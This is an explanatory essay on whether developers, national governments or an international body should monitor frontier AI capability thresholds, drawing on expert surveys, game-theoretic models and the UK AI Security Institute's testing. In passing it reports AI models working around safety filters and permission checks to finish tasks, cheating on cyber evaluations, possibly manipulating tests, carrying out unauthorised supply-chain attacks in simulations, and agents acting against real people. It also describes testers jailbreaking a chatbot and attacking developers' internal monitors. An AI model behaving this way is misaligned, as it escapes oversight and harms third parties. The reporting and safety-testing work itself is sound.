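# Who should monitor frontier AI capability thresholds: states, an international body or the developers

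## What a capability threshold is and what monitoring one involves

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. The companies that train the most advanced systems began publishing such thresholds in 2023, and some lawmakers have since required publication. Monitoring a threshold means finding out whether a system has reached it and making sure the right consequences follow. People disagree about whether the companies themselves, national governments or an international body should do this work.

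Many of the published thresholds concern weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, sets one at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with catastrophic effect. If a new model crosses that threshold, somebody has to notice, and at first only its developer can. Somebody also has to judge the evidence, which consists of test scores and expert opinions that may conflict, and somebody needs the power to hold the model back.

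Anthropic filled all of these roles when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The accompanying report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), explains how the company reached its verdict. Its staff ran most of the tests. Anthropic states in the summary that the model has the capability, but it is less sure in the detailed pages, where it writes that full confidence is difficult, that the test results suggest the model "may" cross the threshold, and that it applies the matching protections as a precaution. Most outsiders can check such a judgement only against what the company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines Anthropic's verdict on a higher threshold for novel weapons, is based on the public evidence.

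### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those close behind them. A developer is a company that trains such models. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, whether the developer, a government or a third party runs it. Some evaluations are sets of questions that a computer can score. In others, experts or novices work with the model for days or weeks.

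A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

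Even when developers share a concern, they word it differently. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's wording about people with basic training names no baseline. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite answers, even with each applying its own wording correctly.

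*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds and red lines. A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm at which someone must act. A red line is an ability that no safeguard would make acceptable, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human approval.

### Four functions

Monitoring involves four functions: getting information, assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold, deciding what happens next, and enforcing that decision.

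California's Senate Bill 53 serves the first of these by requiring large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. As an example of assessment, METR tested Mythos 5.1 for the ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic says the findings agreed with its own view that the risk was low. Anthropic then decided to release the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and to keep the less restricted Mythos version for vetted users.

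The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, uses civil nuclear power as an example of enforcement in its recommendations, *AI risk thresholds*. National regulators inspect nuclear operators and can withdraw their licences.

An organisation can perform one function without having authority over the next. METR could assess Mythos 5.1 but could not stop its release. Its access can also depend on the company it is assessing. METR's *Featured Research* lists its evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with their developers, and its work on DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, as done without company involvement.

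### Why laws count computation

Safety depends on what a model can do, but legislators have often used the amount of computation that went into training it as a proxy. A compute threshold is a set amount of that computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, which a later president rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

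Computation is a practical measure because a developer plans how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can estimate the total before training ends and usually before training starts. Abilities can be tested only once a model exists. Computation is also somewhat related to ability. Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, in which models trained with more data and more computation perform better by a roughly predictable amount. But a regulator cannot tell from a forecast of general performance whether a particular model can help a beginner troubleshoot a failed virus culture.

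In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, 25 of the 45 participants described training computation as an imperfect proxy for risk. One called it "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". Any fixed computation threshold also becomes less meaningful as training methods become more efficient.

The experts surveyed rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed fairly firmly (1.20) that nobody should use a compute threshold alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They agreed less strongly (0.68) with using one as a filter to pick out models for closer testing. Private-sector experts averaged −0.17 on the second statement, compared with 0.79 for everyone else.

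### Why release is too late a moment to look

Checking frontier AI models only when they go on sale, as regulators do with many products, would miss internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model inside the company. Internal deployment often starts before the public sees the model, and some models used this way are never released.

Some thresholds concern this internal use. Anthropic sets one at models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that plausibly double the pace of AI progress. Such a model would do its most consequential work inside the company. Anthropic also expects the risk of sabotage by an AI system to arise first within AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Thieves could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained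 model, before its launch.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before deployment, and security controls during development, for capabilities the company grades High. For capabilities it grades Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An outside body could not check compliance with the Critical rule by examining finished products.

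An outside monitor would not see what the developer sees. For example, the public knows that Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety filters or permission checks to finish a task because Anthropic monitored its own internal use of the model and published the results. It found this behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

The surveyed experts most strongly supported evaluation before deployment (1.46), followed closely by checks at regular intervals (1.41). They gave less support to evaluation during training (0.83).

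### Why a threshold is hard to read

The tests used to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold are poor. Anthropic's automated biology tests of Mythos 5.1 are an example. On a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, where human experts had averaged 0.22. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. A third kind of test asked the model to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus, and it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this last test is a good measure of whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test.

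Scores like these show that the model knows enough to matter, but not that a beginner could make a weapon with its help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure directly how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use the internet but not AI models. The other group could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

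So strong test scores had not led to finished laboratory work. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the result offers limited reassurance, because nine successes in total are too few to settle much and the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, a more than twofold improvement.

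Results also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Careless elicitation makes a capable model look weak. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests score badly on tests of dangerous capabilities simply because they refuse. Anthropic therefore used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed for several evaluations, and even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks it compared. Anthropic also worries that models may increasingly be able to detect a test and manipulate it, a problem that better elicitation may not solve.

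Results also depend on who is using the model. Of three chemistry specialists who judged how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a weapon, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a score of 0. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues similarly found that their novices had trouble getting accurate answers for the harder tasks. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's skill as much as the model's capability, and users may get better with practice.

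Slow tests give better evidence than quick ones, which prove little about the current model, but people may have stopped using the tested model by the time the results appear. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. Anthropic, which had supported the trial, acknowledged that more powerful models arrive before such studies finish in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post about an earlier revision of its policy. The post also described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity".

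### Whom specialists would trust with it

The survey by Schuett and colleagues is a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The questions included who should set thresholds and who should verify whether a system has exceeded them.

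| Task | Who should do it | Mean agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| | Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Companies alone | −1.43 |
| Verifying them | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
| | State actors | 0.89 |
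| | Companies themselves | 0.79 |
| | Third-party auditors, with or without accreditation | 0.46 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts agreed most with the one that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the one that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). The experts also wanted thresholds that government authorities can enforce (1.46) and that match across countries (1.14). They thought a developer should tell an independent public body if its model exceeds a capability threshold (1.16), although respondents from the private sector agreed with this much less (0.5) than the rest (1.33). They gave weaker support to pausing development and deployment when a company cannot find adequate safeguards (0.83).

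These numbers reflect the views of one group at one time. About a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, and nearly a third lived in the United States. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds are a good tool, and some participants objected that they are not.

The experts' answers are compatible with several arrangements. In state-led monitoring, a national government watches the developers under its jurisdiction. In intergovernmental monitoring, several states create a body and give it a mandate to watch. In developer-run monitoring, a company tests its own models and decides what to do about the results, usually under a safety framework it wrote itself. Governments can also combine national and international levels, as they do in civil nuclear power. CFG notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency outlines which nuclear regulatory institutions a country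 should have and what they should do, and each country decides how to build them.

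## Why monitoring is argued to be a public task, and at which level

The case for government monitoring is older than the published thresholds. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI kept surprising governments because they lacked detailed and timely information about it. They wanted governments to measure AI systems continuously, much as they already track inflation and road traffic. One of their examples was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed unevenly across demographic groups.

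They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments had no tools to deal with. Surprised lawmakers would write hurried and imprecise laws, and private funders would pay for measurement schemes that served commercial interests.

The proposal was modest by today's standards. Governments would test what an ordinary customer could buy, and according to a footnote, the proposal did not seek privileged access to companies' internal property. Such a monitor would learn nothing about a model that its developer used only inside the company.

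*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks for much more. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that governments may one day decide AI development is too dangerous and find that they can no longer restrain it. The paper counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of such a model. Training it may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few may be enough to run it. Governments therefore need to know how close developers are to such a model before it exists. At a minimum, Barnett wants mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, plus protection for whistleblowers. Further options include outside audits, interviews with staff, and resident inspectors like those of the US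 Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The reasons for making this a public task are of uneven strength, and some of them would justify a private monitor just as well.

### Developers judge their own products

A developer has a stake in whether its model is found to have crossed a threshold, because it may then have to delay a product or pay for stronger safeguards. Whittlestone and Clark warned that without active government involvement, industry could capture the standards and "mark their own work". Outsiders still do little checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that external audits of compliance with safety frameworks are not standardised. It also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

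This is a good reason for an outside check, but a private auditor could carry it out. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, specialists rated accredited third parties above state actors for verifying thresholds.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine auditing regimes, mostly American, divide the work between public and private bodies. The regimes include those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive or checking was expensive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess the auditors.

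Stein and colleagues compare the most safety-critical tests of frontier models to aviation and recommend that public bodies take part in them directly, especially when the tests need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle most reviews of a company's governance and security, as well as tests that only involve asking a model questions and reading its answers.

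Their study describes how regulators have divided the work but does not measure whether the division kept anyone safe. It does identify a weakness in private auditing, since auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the company they audit. A government can reduce that problem without running the tests itself if it, rather than the developer, chooses the auditor.

### The harm falls on people who are not customers

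A company tends to lose customers when its product hurts them, but a pathogen made with the help of an AI model would mostly hurt people who had never used the model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes such cases as market failures. Companies bear only part of the cost of the harm, so they have too little reason to spend money preventing it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, called the arrangement "privatized profits but socialized harms".

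Markets reward some investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, each of which loses money when the AI makes a mistake. For example, a travel agency might suffer if its chatbot gave customers bad legal advice. In the model, competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The developer may spend too little because it collects only part of the benefit. But the model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and its firms invest in safety because accidents cost them money. It gives no reason to expect the same incentive when the harm falls on third parties.

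Courts could make developers pay for harm to strangers, and insurers could then charge careless developers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines this alternative. However, current liability law would probably not cover many harms that arise from several AI systems interacting, because victims could not show which developer caused them. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, and damages come only after the harm, whereas capability thresholds exist so that someone acts earlier.

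### Powers that private bodies lack

An auditor hired by a developer sees only what the developer agrees to show. A legislature can require every developer to report, including those that would never hire an auditor. Governments also have secret intelligence, for example about groups trying to obtain weapons. Whittlestone and Clark expected some security monitoring to rely on classified data, or on confidential exchanges between companies and governments.

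But a government agency has only the powers the law gives it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), to show that a law covers an internal model, a regulator may need to know how much computation went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it. Yet the regulator may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. A general duty to report internal models would avoid this problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that such reports could cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

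A public regulator's power to stop a developer that disagrees is the hardest for a private body to replace. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the agency "strong" on accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe what a company does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. The ratings are one author's judgement, but the three conditions are useful for comparing regulators with private auditors. An auditor can secure the first two by contract, but if it tried to impose consequences, the developer could end the contract.

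### Two developers and a monitor

A developer may refuse to stop even if it would like everyone to stop. Suppose developers A and B are both close to a dangerous capability, and each must choose whether to pause or continue. In the illustrative numbers below, higher is better and A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

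Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Anthropic has made a similar collective-action argument about its own commitments.

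Now suppose a monitor detects continuing with probability p and imposes a penalty F when it does, so the expected penalty for continuing is pF. Continuing then gives A an expected 4 − pF if B pauses and 1 − pF if B continues, while pausing still gives 3 or 0. Without the monitor, A gained exactly 1 by continuing in either case, so pausing is now A's best choice when pF is at least 1 (at exactly 1, the two choices tie). F must therefore be at least 2 if the monitor catches half of all violations, and at least 10 if it catches one in ten.

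A monitor with weak detection therefore needs heavy penalties, which the law or the developer's finances may not allow. If the law capped the penalty F at 5, the monitor would have to catch at least one violation in five. False alarms raise the required penalty. If the monitor has a probability q of penalising a developer that did pause, the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ 1. With a detection probability p of 0.5 and q at 0.1, the minimum penalty rises from 2 to 2.5. Capability tests are hard to interpret, so a real monitor would both miss violations and penalise developers that had paused.

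The monitor also needs a reason to keep inspecting. Economists study this problem with the inspection game, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out in its standard form. Inspectors bear a cost for each inspection and earn a reward for each violation they find. If nobody breaks the rules, inspectors lose money by inspecting, so they stop, and breaking the rules becomes profitable again. If the gain from cheating is 1 and the penalty is F, inspectors check at a rate of 1/F in equilibrium, and the rate of cheating equals the inspectors' cost divided by their reward. A heavier penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections and the same amount of cheating. A public monitor can avoid this result if the law requires it to inspect and its budget does not depend on catching anyone.

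Real people may respond less predictably to penalties. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected less unsafe play in the 90% group than in the 60% group but found no significant difference.

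In further exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. The players were individuals in a simple game, but if companies behave similarly, a monitor might achieve as much by assuring each developer that its rival has paused as by threatening a larger fine.

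### The same game between governments

If developer A is in one country and developer B is in another, and each government polices only its own developer, either government could set a penalty large enough to make its developer pause. But if only one government does so, its developer falls behind and the other country gains the lead.

If each country gets the same result as its developer, the table also describes the governments, with "enforces a pause" in place of "pauses". Each government does better by not enforcing, whatever the other does, so both countries end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The fine cannot solve this problem because it moves money from a company to the treasury of the same country, so the country as a whole loses nothing by letting its developer continue. Only another state, or a body that several states create, could penalize the country.

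Governments may not share their developers' interests so completely, because they also have to consider their own populations. If continuing development at home would cause a government's population an expected harm of 1 or more, which the developer ignores, the government does at least as well by enforcing a pause unilaterally. An international monitor is therefore most needed when much of the harm falls abroad or when leadership in AI brings a large advantage.

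*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a richer version in which two governments agree to pause but each may advance in secret. A government that discovers cheating in time restarts its own development, and this threat deters the other from cheating. An agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

That gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a cheating country could reach the frontier sooner and leave its rival less time to react. In Gan's main example, an agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are not forecasts, because the inputs come from a scenario rather than measurements, but the model shows why the cost of monitoring could determine whether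 governments can agree at all.

Gan also finds that a country has some scope to act alone. In the same example, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because much of the rival's progress came from copying the leader. But some domestic rules reduce the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe while raising the chance for the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up.

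### The case for an intergovernmental body

Rivalry between states is one argument for an international monitor. Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and that almost any sustained restraint therefore requires states to verify one another's conduct. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, similarly expect the geopolitical benefits of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it properly.

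One argument for international monitoring is that harm from AI can cross borders. Ho and colleagues point out that people can use AI products from abroad and be harmed by accidents and misuse that happen abroad, so a country's rules may fail to manage the risks even within its own borders. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls regulatory arbitrage.

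An international body could also give a voice to countries that have no frontier developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers in the United States produced 64.5% of "notable" models, a broader group than frontier models, in 2024, and developers in China produced 24.2%. If only the US and Chinese governments monitored developers, other countries would learn about a dangerous capability when one of the two chose to disclose it.

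These countries may want access as well as warnings. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a dilemma for governments whose companies build frontier AI. Defenders in allied countries need some of the same abilities that justify restricting a model, such as finding weaknesses in software.

Countries can have a voice in setting rules without having the power to inspect laboratories. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, wanted the United Nations to give less powerful countries more of a voice and help share the benefits of AI. They thought it lacked the technical capacity to oversee the models, because safety expertise and computing power were concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, so they advised it to focus on norms and consensus. Ho and colleagues call adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides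 "highly difficult" and do not resolve how to persuade states to take part.

### The case for starting with states

Rost applies the principle of subsidiarity, under which authority belongs at the lowest level where it can work effectively. National governments already have courts, police and the power to fine companies, while an international body would have to obtain comparable powers from its members. Because so much AI development takes place in two countries, two legal systems could reach most of it.

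National governments can also act sooner than an international body. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that countries with different priorities may negotiate for a long time, and that common rules leave less room to try different approaches. But national governments are also slow compared with AI development. The report notes that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

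The need for secrecy is another argument for national monitoring. An inspector may see information that would help a thief copy a model or a rival state catch up, and a government can vet its own staff before giving them access. Barnett expects states may turn inspectors away from sensitive military sites, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust.

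Voters can also remove a government that monitors badly, but they have no comparable power over an international secretariat. This advantage of national monitoring is limited, because people in other countries may suffer the consequences of bad monitoring without having a vote.

National and international monitoring can work together. Under Barnett's plan for restraint, states would apply the rules at home and accept international verification, and domestic reports would supply much of what the international verifiers checked. The disagreement is mainly about how long international monitoring can wait. If a dangerous capability is years away, governments can build national systems first and connect them later.

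Barnett doubts that anyone will know when it is too late. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year by an estimated factor of 3 to 60, so each year of delay could allow more groups to build a dangerous model and give an eventual international body more places to monitor. Barnett sees this as a reason for the United States and China to begin diplomacy now, starting by exchanging information about data centres and capabilities.

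### Objections to any public monitor

Sceptics doubt that governments know enough to do the monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research. Rost treats the ability to evaluate a system independently as necessary for all oversight, and warns that this ability weakens as systems become more capable than the people monitoring them.

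Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments will learn by doing the work in-house. They suggest starting with small projects that meet a clear policy need, because a measurement office could easily produce information that no decision-maker uses. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff, though they call their figures rough.

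More staff will not fix poor tests, a weakness Barnett also acknowledges. But developers face the same problem, so poor tests are a reason to distrust confident verdicts from anyone rather than to leave the verdicts to developers.

The monitor might also come to serve the companies it is supposed to watch. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as their economic and political power grows. A public agency may depend on developers for access and technical knowledge. But private monitors face the same danger, because companies can fund them directly. Stein and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their clients and funding, and that public bodies review the auditors' work. They would fund the system partly through industry fees, which would reduce the cost to taxpayers but could give companies some influence unless the law fixed the fees.

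A government could also abuse the monitor's powers. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that monitoring could give a country a "strategic edge", for instance by showing which capabilities to develop. An agency created to watch for danger could then end up helping its country race to develop them. Barnett's fuller plan would also intrude on many people's work, because it would restrict some AI research and could enforce those restrictions by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly.

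The usual safeguard is a right to challenge the monitor's decisions. Rost draws on the idea of non-domination, which requires that people can contest, review and override decisions that affect them. In practice this could mean appeals to a court and published reasons. Such rights are hard to exercise when the evidence is secret, so the secrecy that favours national monitoring also makes a national monitor harder to hold to account. The same principle is an argument against leaving all monitoring to developers, since people whom a dangerous model puts at risk usually cannot overrule the company that built it.

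The last common objection is that monitoring would slow innovation. In Tsoy's model, a legal safety minimum increases spending on safety, but strict rules reduce profits, which might slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Reporting requirements should cost less than strict safety standards, and Barnett describes the near-term measures as relatively cheap. Common international standards might even save money, because inconsistent national rules can slow development, as Ho and colleagues note.

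When a monitor orders a pause, what a developer loses by complying depends on who else pauses. In the two-developer game, both developers are better off under a rule that binds them both, but a developer bound alone ends up with nothing. The game assumes that both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Someone who expects great benefits or little danger from faster AI would assign different payoffs and might see no dilemma for a monitor to solve.

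## United Kingdom: a government institute that tests without power to compel

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models before their release, and some of its senior staff used to work for the companies that make them. This partly answers sceptics of public monitoring, who doubt that governments can understand frontier AI well enough to judge it. But AISI has no legal power to obtain a model and cannot stop a developer from releasing one.

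The government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety, and at first called it the AI Safety Institute. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding a year and priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 ministers promised it another £120 million, almost twice its annual funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

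Its leaders come from the industry and the security services. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the Prime Minister, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, interim director until Henry de Zoete took over, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

The institute began inside the science ministry and reports its findings to ministers and officials across government. By September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, held a post spanning the Cabinet Office and a department for business, innovation, science and trade. Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He called the meeting central to an inquiry his committee was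 trying to finish (Byrne, 2026, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### How the institute gets its models

Developers hand over their models voluntarily. By April 2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their systems, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes this as reliance on the companies' goodwill. The companies benefit because the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

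Companies that cooperate voluntarily can give the institute access that a customer would not get. The institute says it has privileged access to how some companies develop their models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own AI systems. These monitors matter most during internal deployment.

The AI Security Institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 it compared them with closed models on cyberattack tasks and found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government without access to closed models could therefore test open-weight ones to estimate what closed models could do about half a year earlier,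 but that is too late to inform a decision about their release.

### What a capable state tester can see

The institute studies whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, whether they can carry out AI research or copy themselves without human help, and whether they behave as their developers intend. It also tests safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

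The institute's cyber tests are the best example of what a well-equipped government can add to question-and-answer exams. It builds cyber ranges, which are networks of computers made to be attacked safely. One simulates a 32-step attack. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a model has to carry out the sequence as well as know how each technique works.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

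Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. Suppose for simplicity that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a single failure ends the attempt. A model that completes the attack three times in ten then succeeds at about 96% of individual steps, and one that completes it six times in ten succeeds at about 98%. A gain of about two percentage points per step, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore doubles the rate of completed attacks.

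Ten attempts per version is a small sample, however. If the two versions of Mythos were equally capable and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the later version would still account for six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. The evidence that a model could finish at all is firmer, but it does not establish that the model could break into a well-defended company, because real defenders watch their networks and respond.

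The institute also tracks how quickly these abilities grow by measuring the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, judged by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raises the estimated yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. The strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

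A trend like this gives a government some warning before a model crosses a threshold, which a test of one model cannot do. But the institute itself calls the set of tasks behind the estimate narrow, and a model's score depends on how much computation the testers let it use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that tests allowing little computation can make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating can make a model look stronger than it is, and in July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

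Some tests examine what a model tends to do without being asked. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and published a finding on 28 September 2026, after the model was out. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations cannot establish how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they can reveal changes between models that a developer might prefer not to publicise.

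Government testers can also make mistakes, as the institute did in July 2026 when agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

### What happens after a worrying result

When the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, warn the government and publish. What happens next depends on other people.

After the institute tested Mythos Preview in April, ministers wrote to companies. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* reported that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any the institute had assessed before, and that frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. The institute also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use the same capabilities. These steps help potential victims prepare, whatever the developer decides.

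The institute can also reach the top of government quickly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The government published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

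Burnham responded by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promising to seek a G20 agreement in 2027. He had also called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He could only ask, because no British law requires a developer to slow down or submit to a test in response to such a warning.

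In the two-developer game, the institute raises the chance of detection, but the legal penalty is zero. Better tests alone therefore cannot deter developers, although a developer may still fear bad publicity or losing customers.

### The American block of autumn 2026

An arrangement based on goodwill also depends on the developers' home government. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

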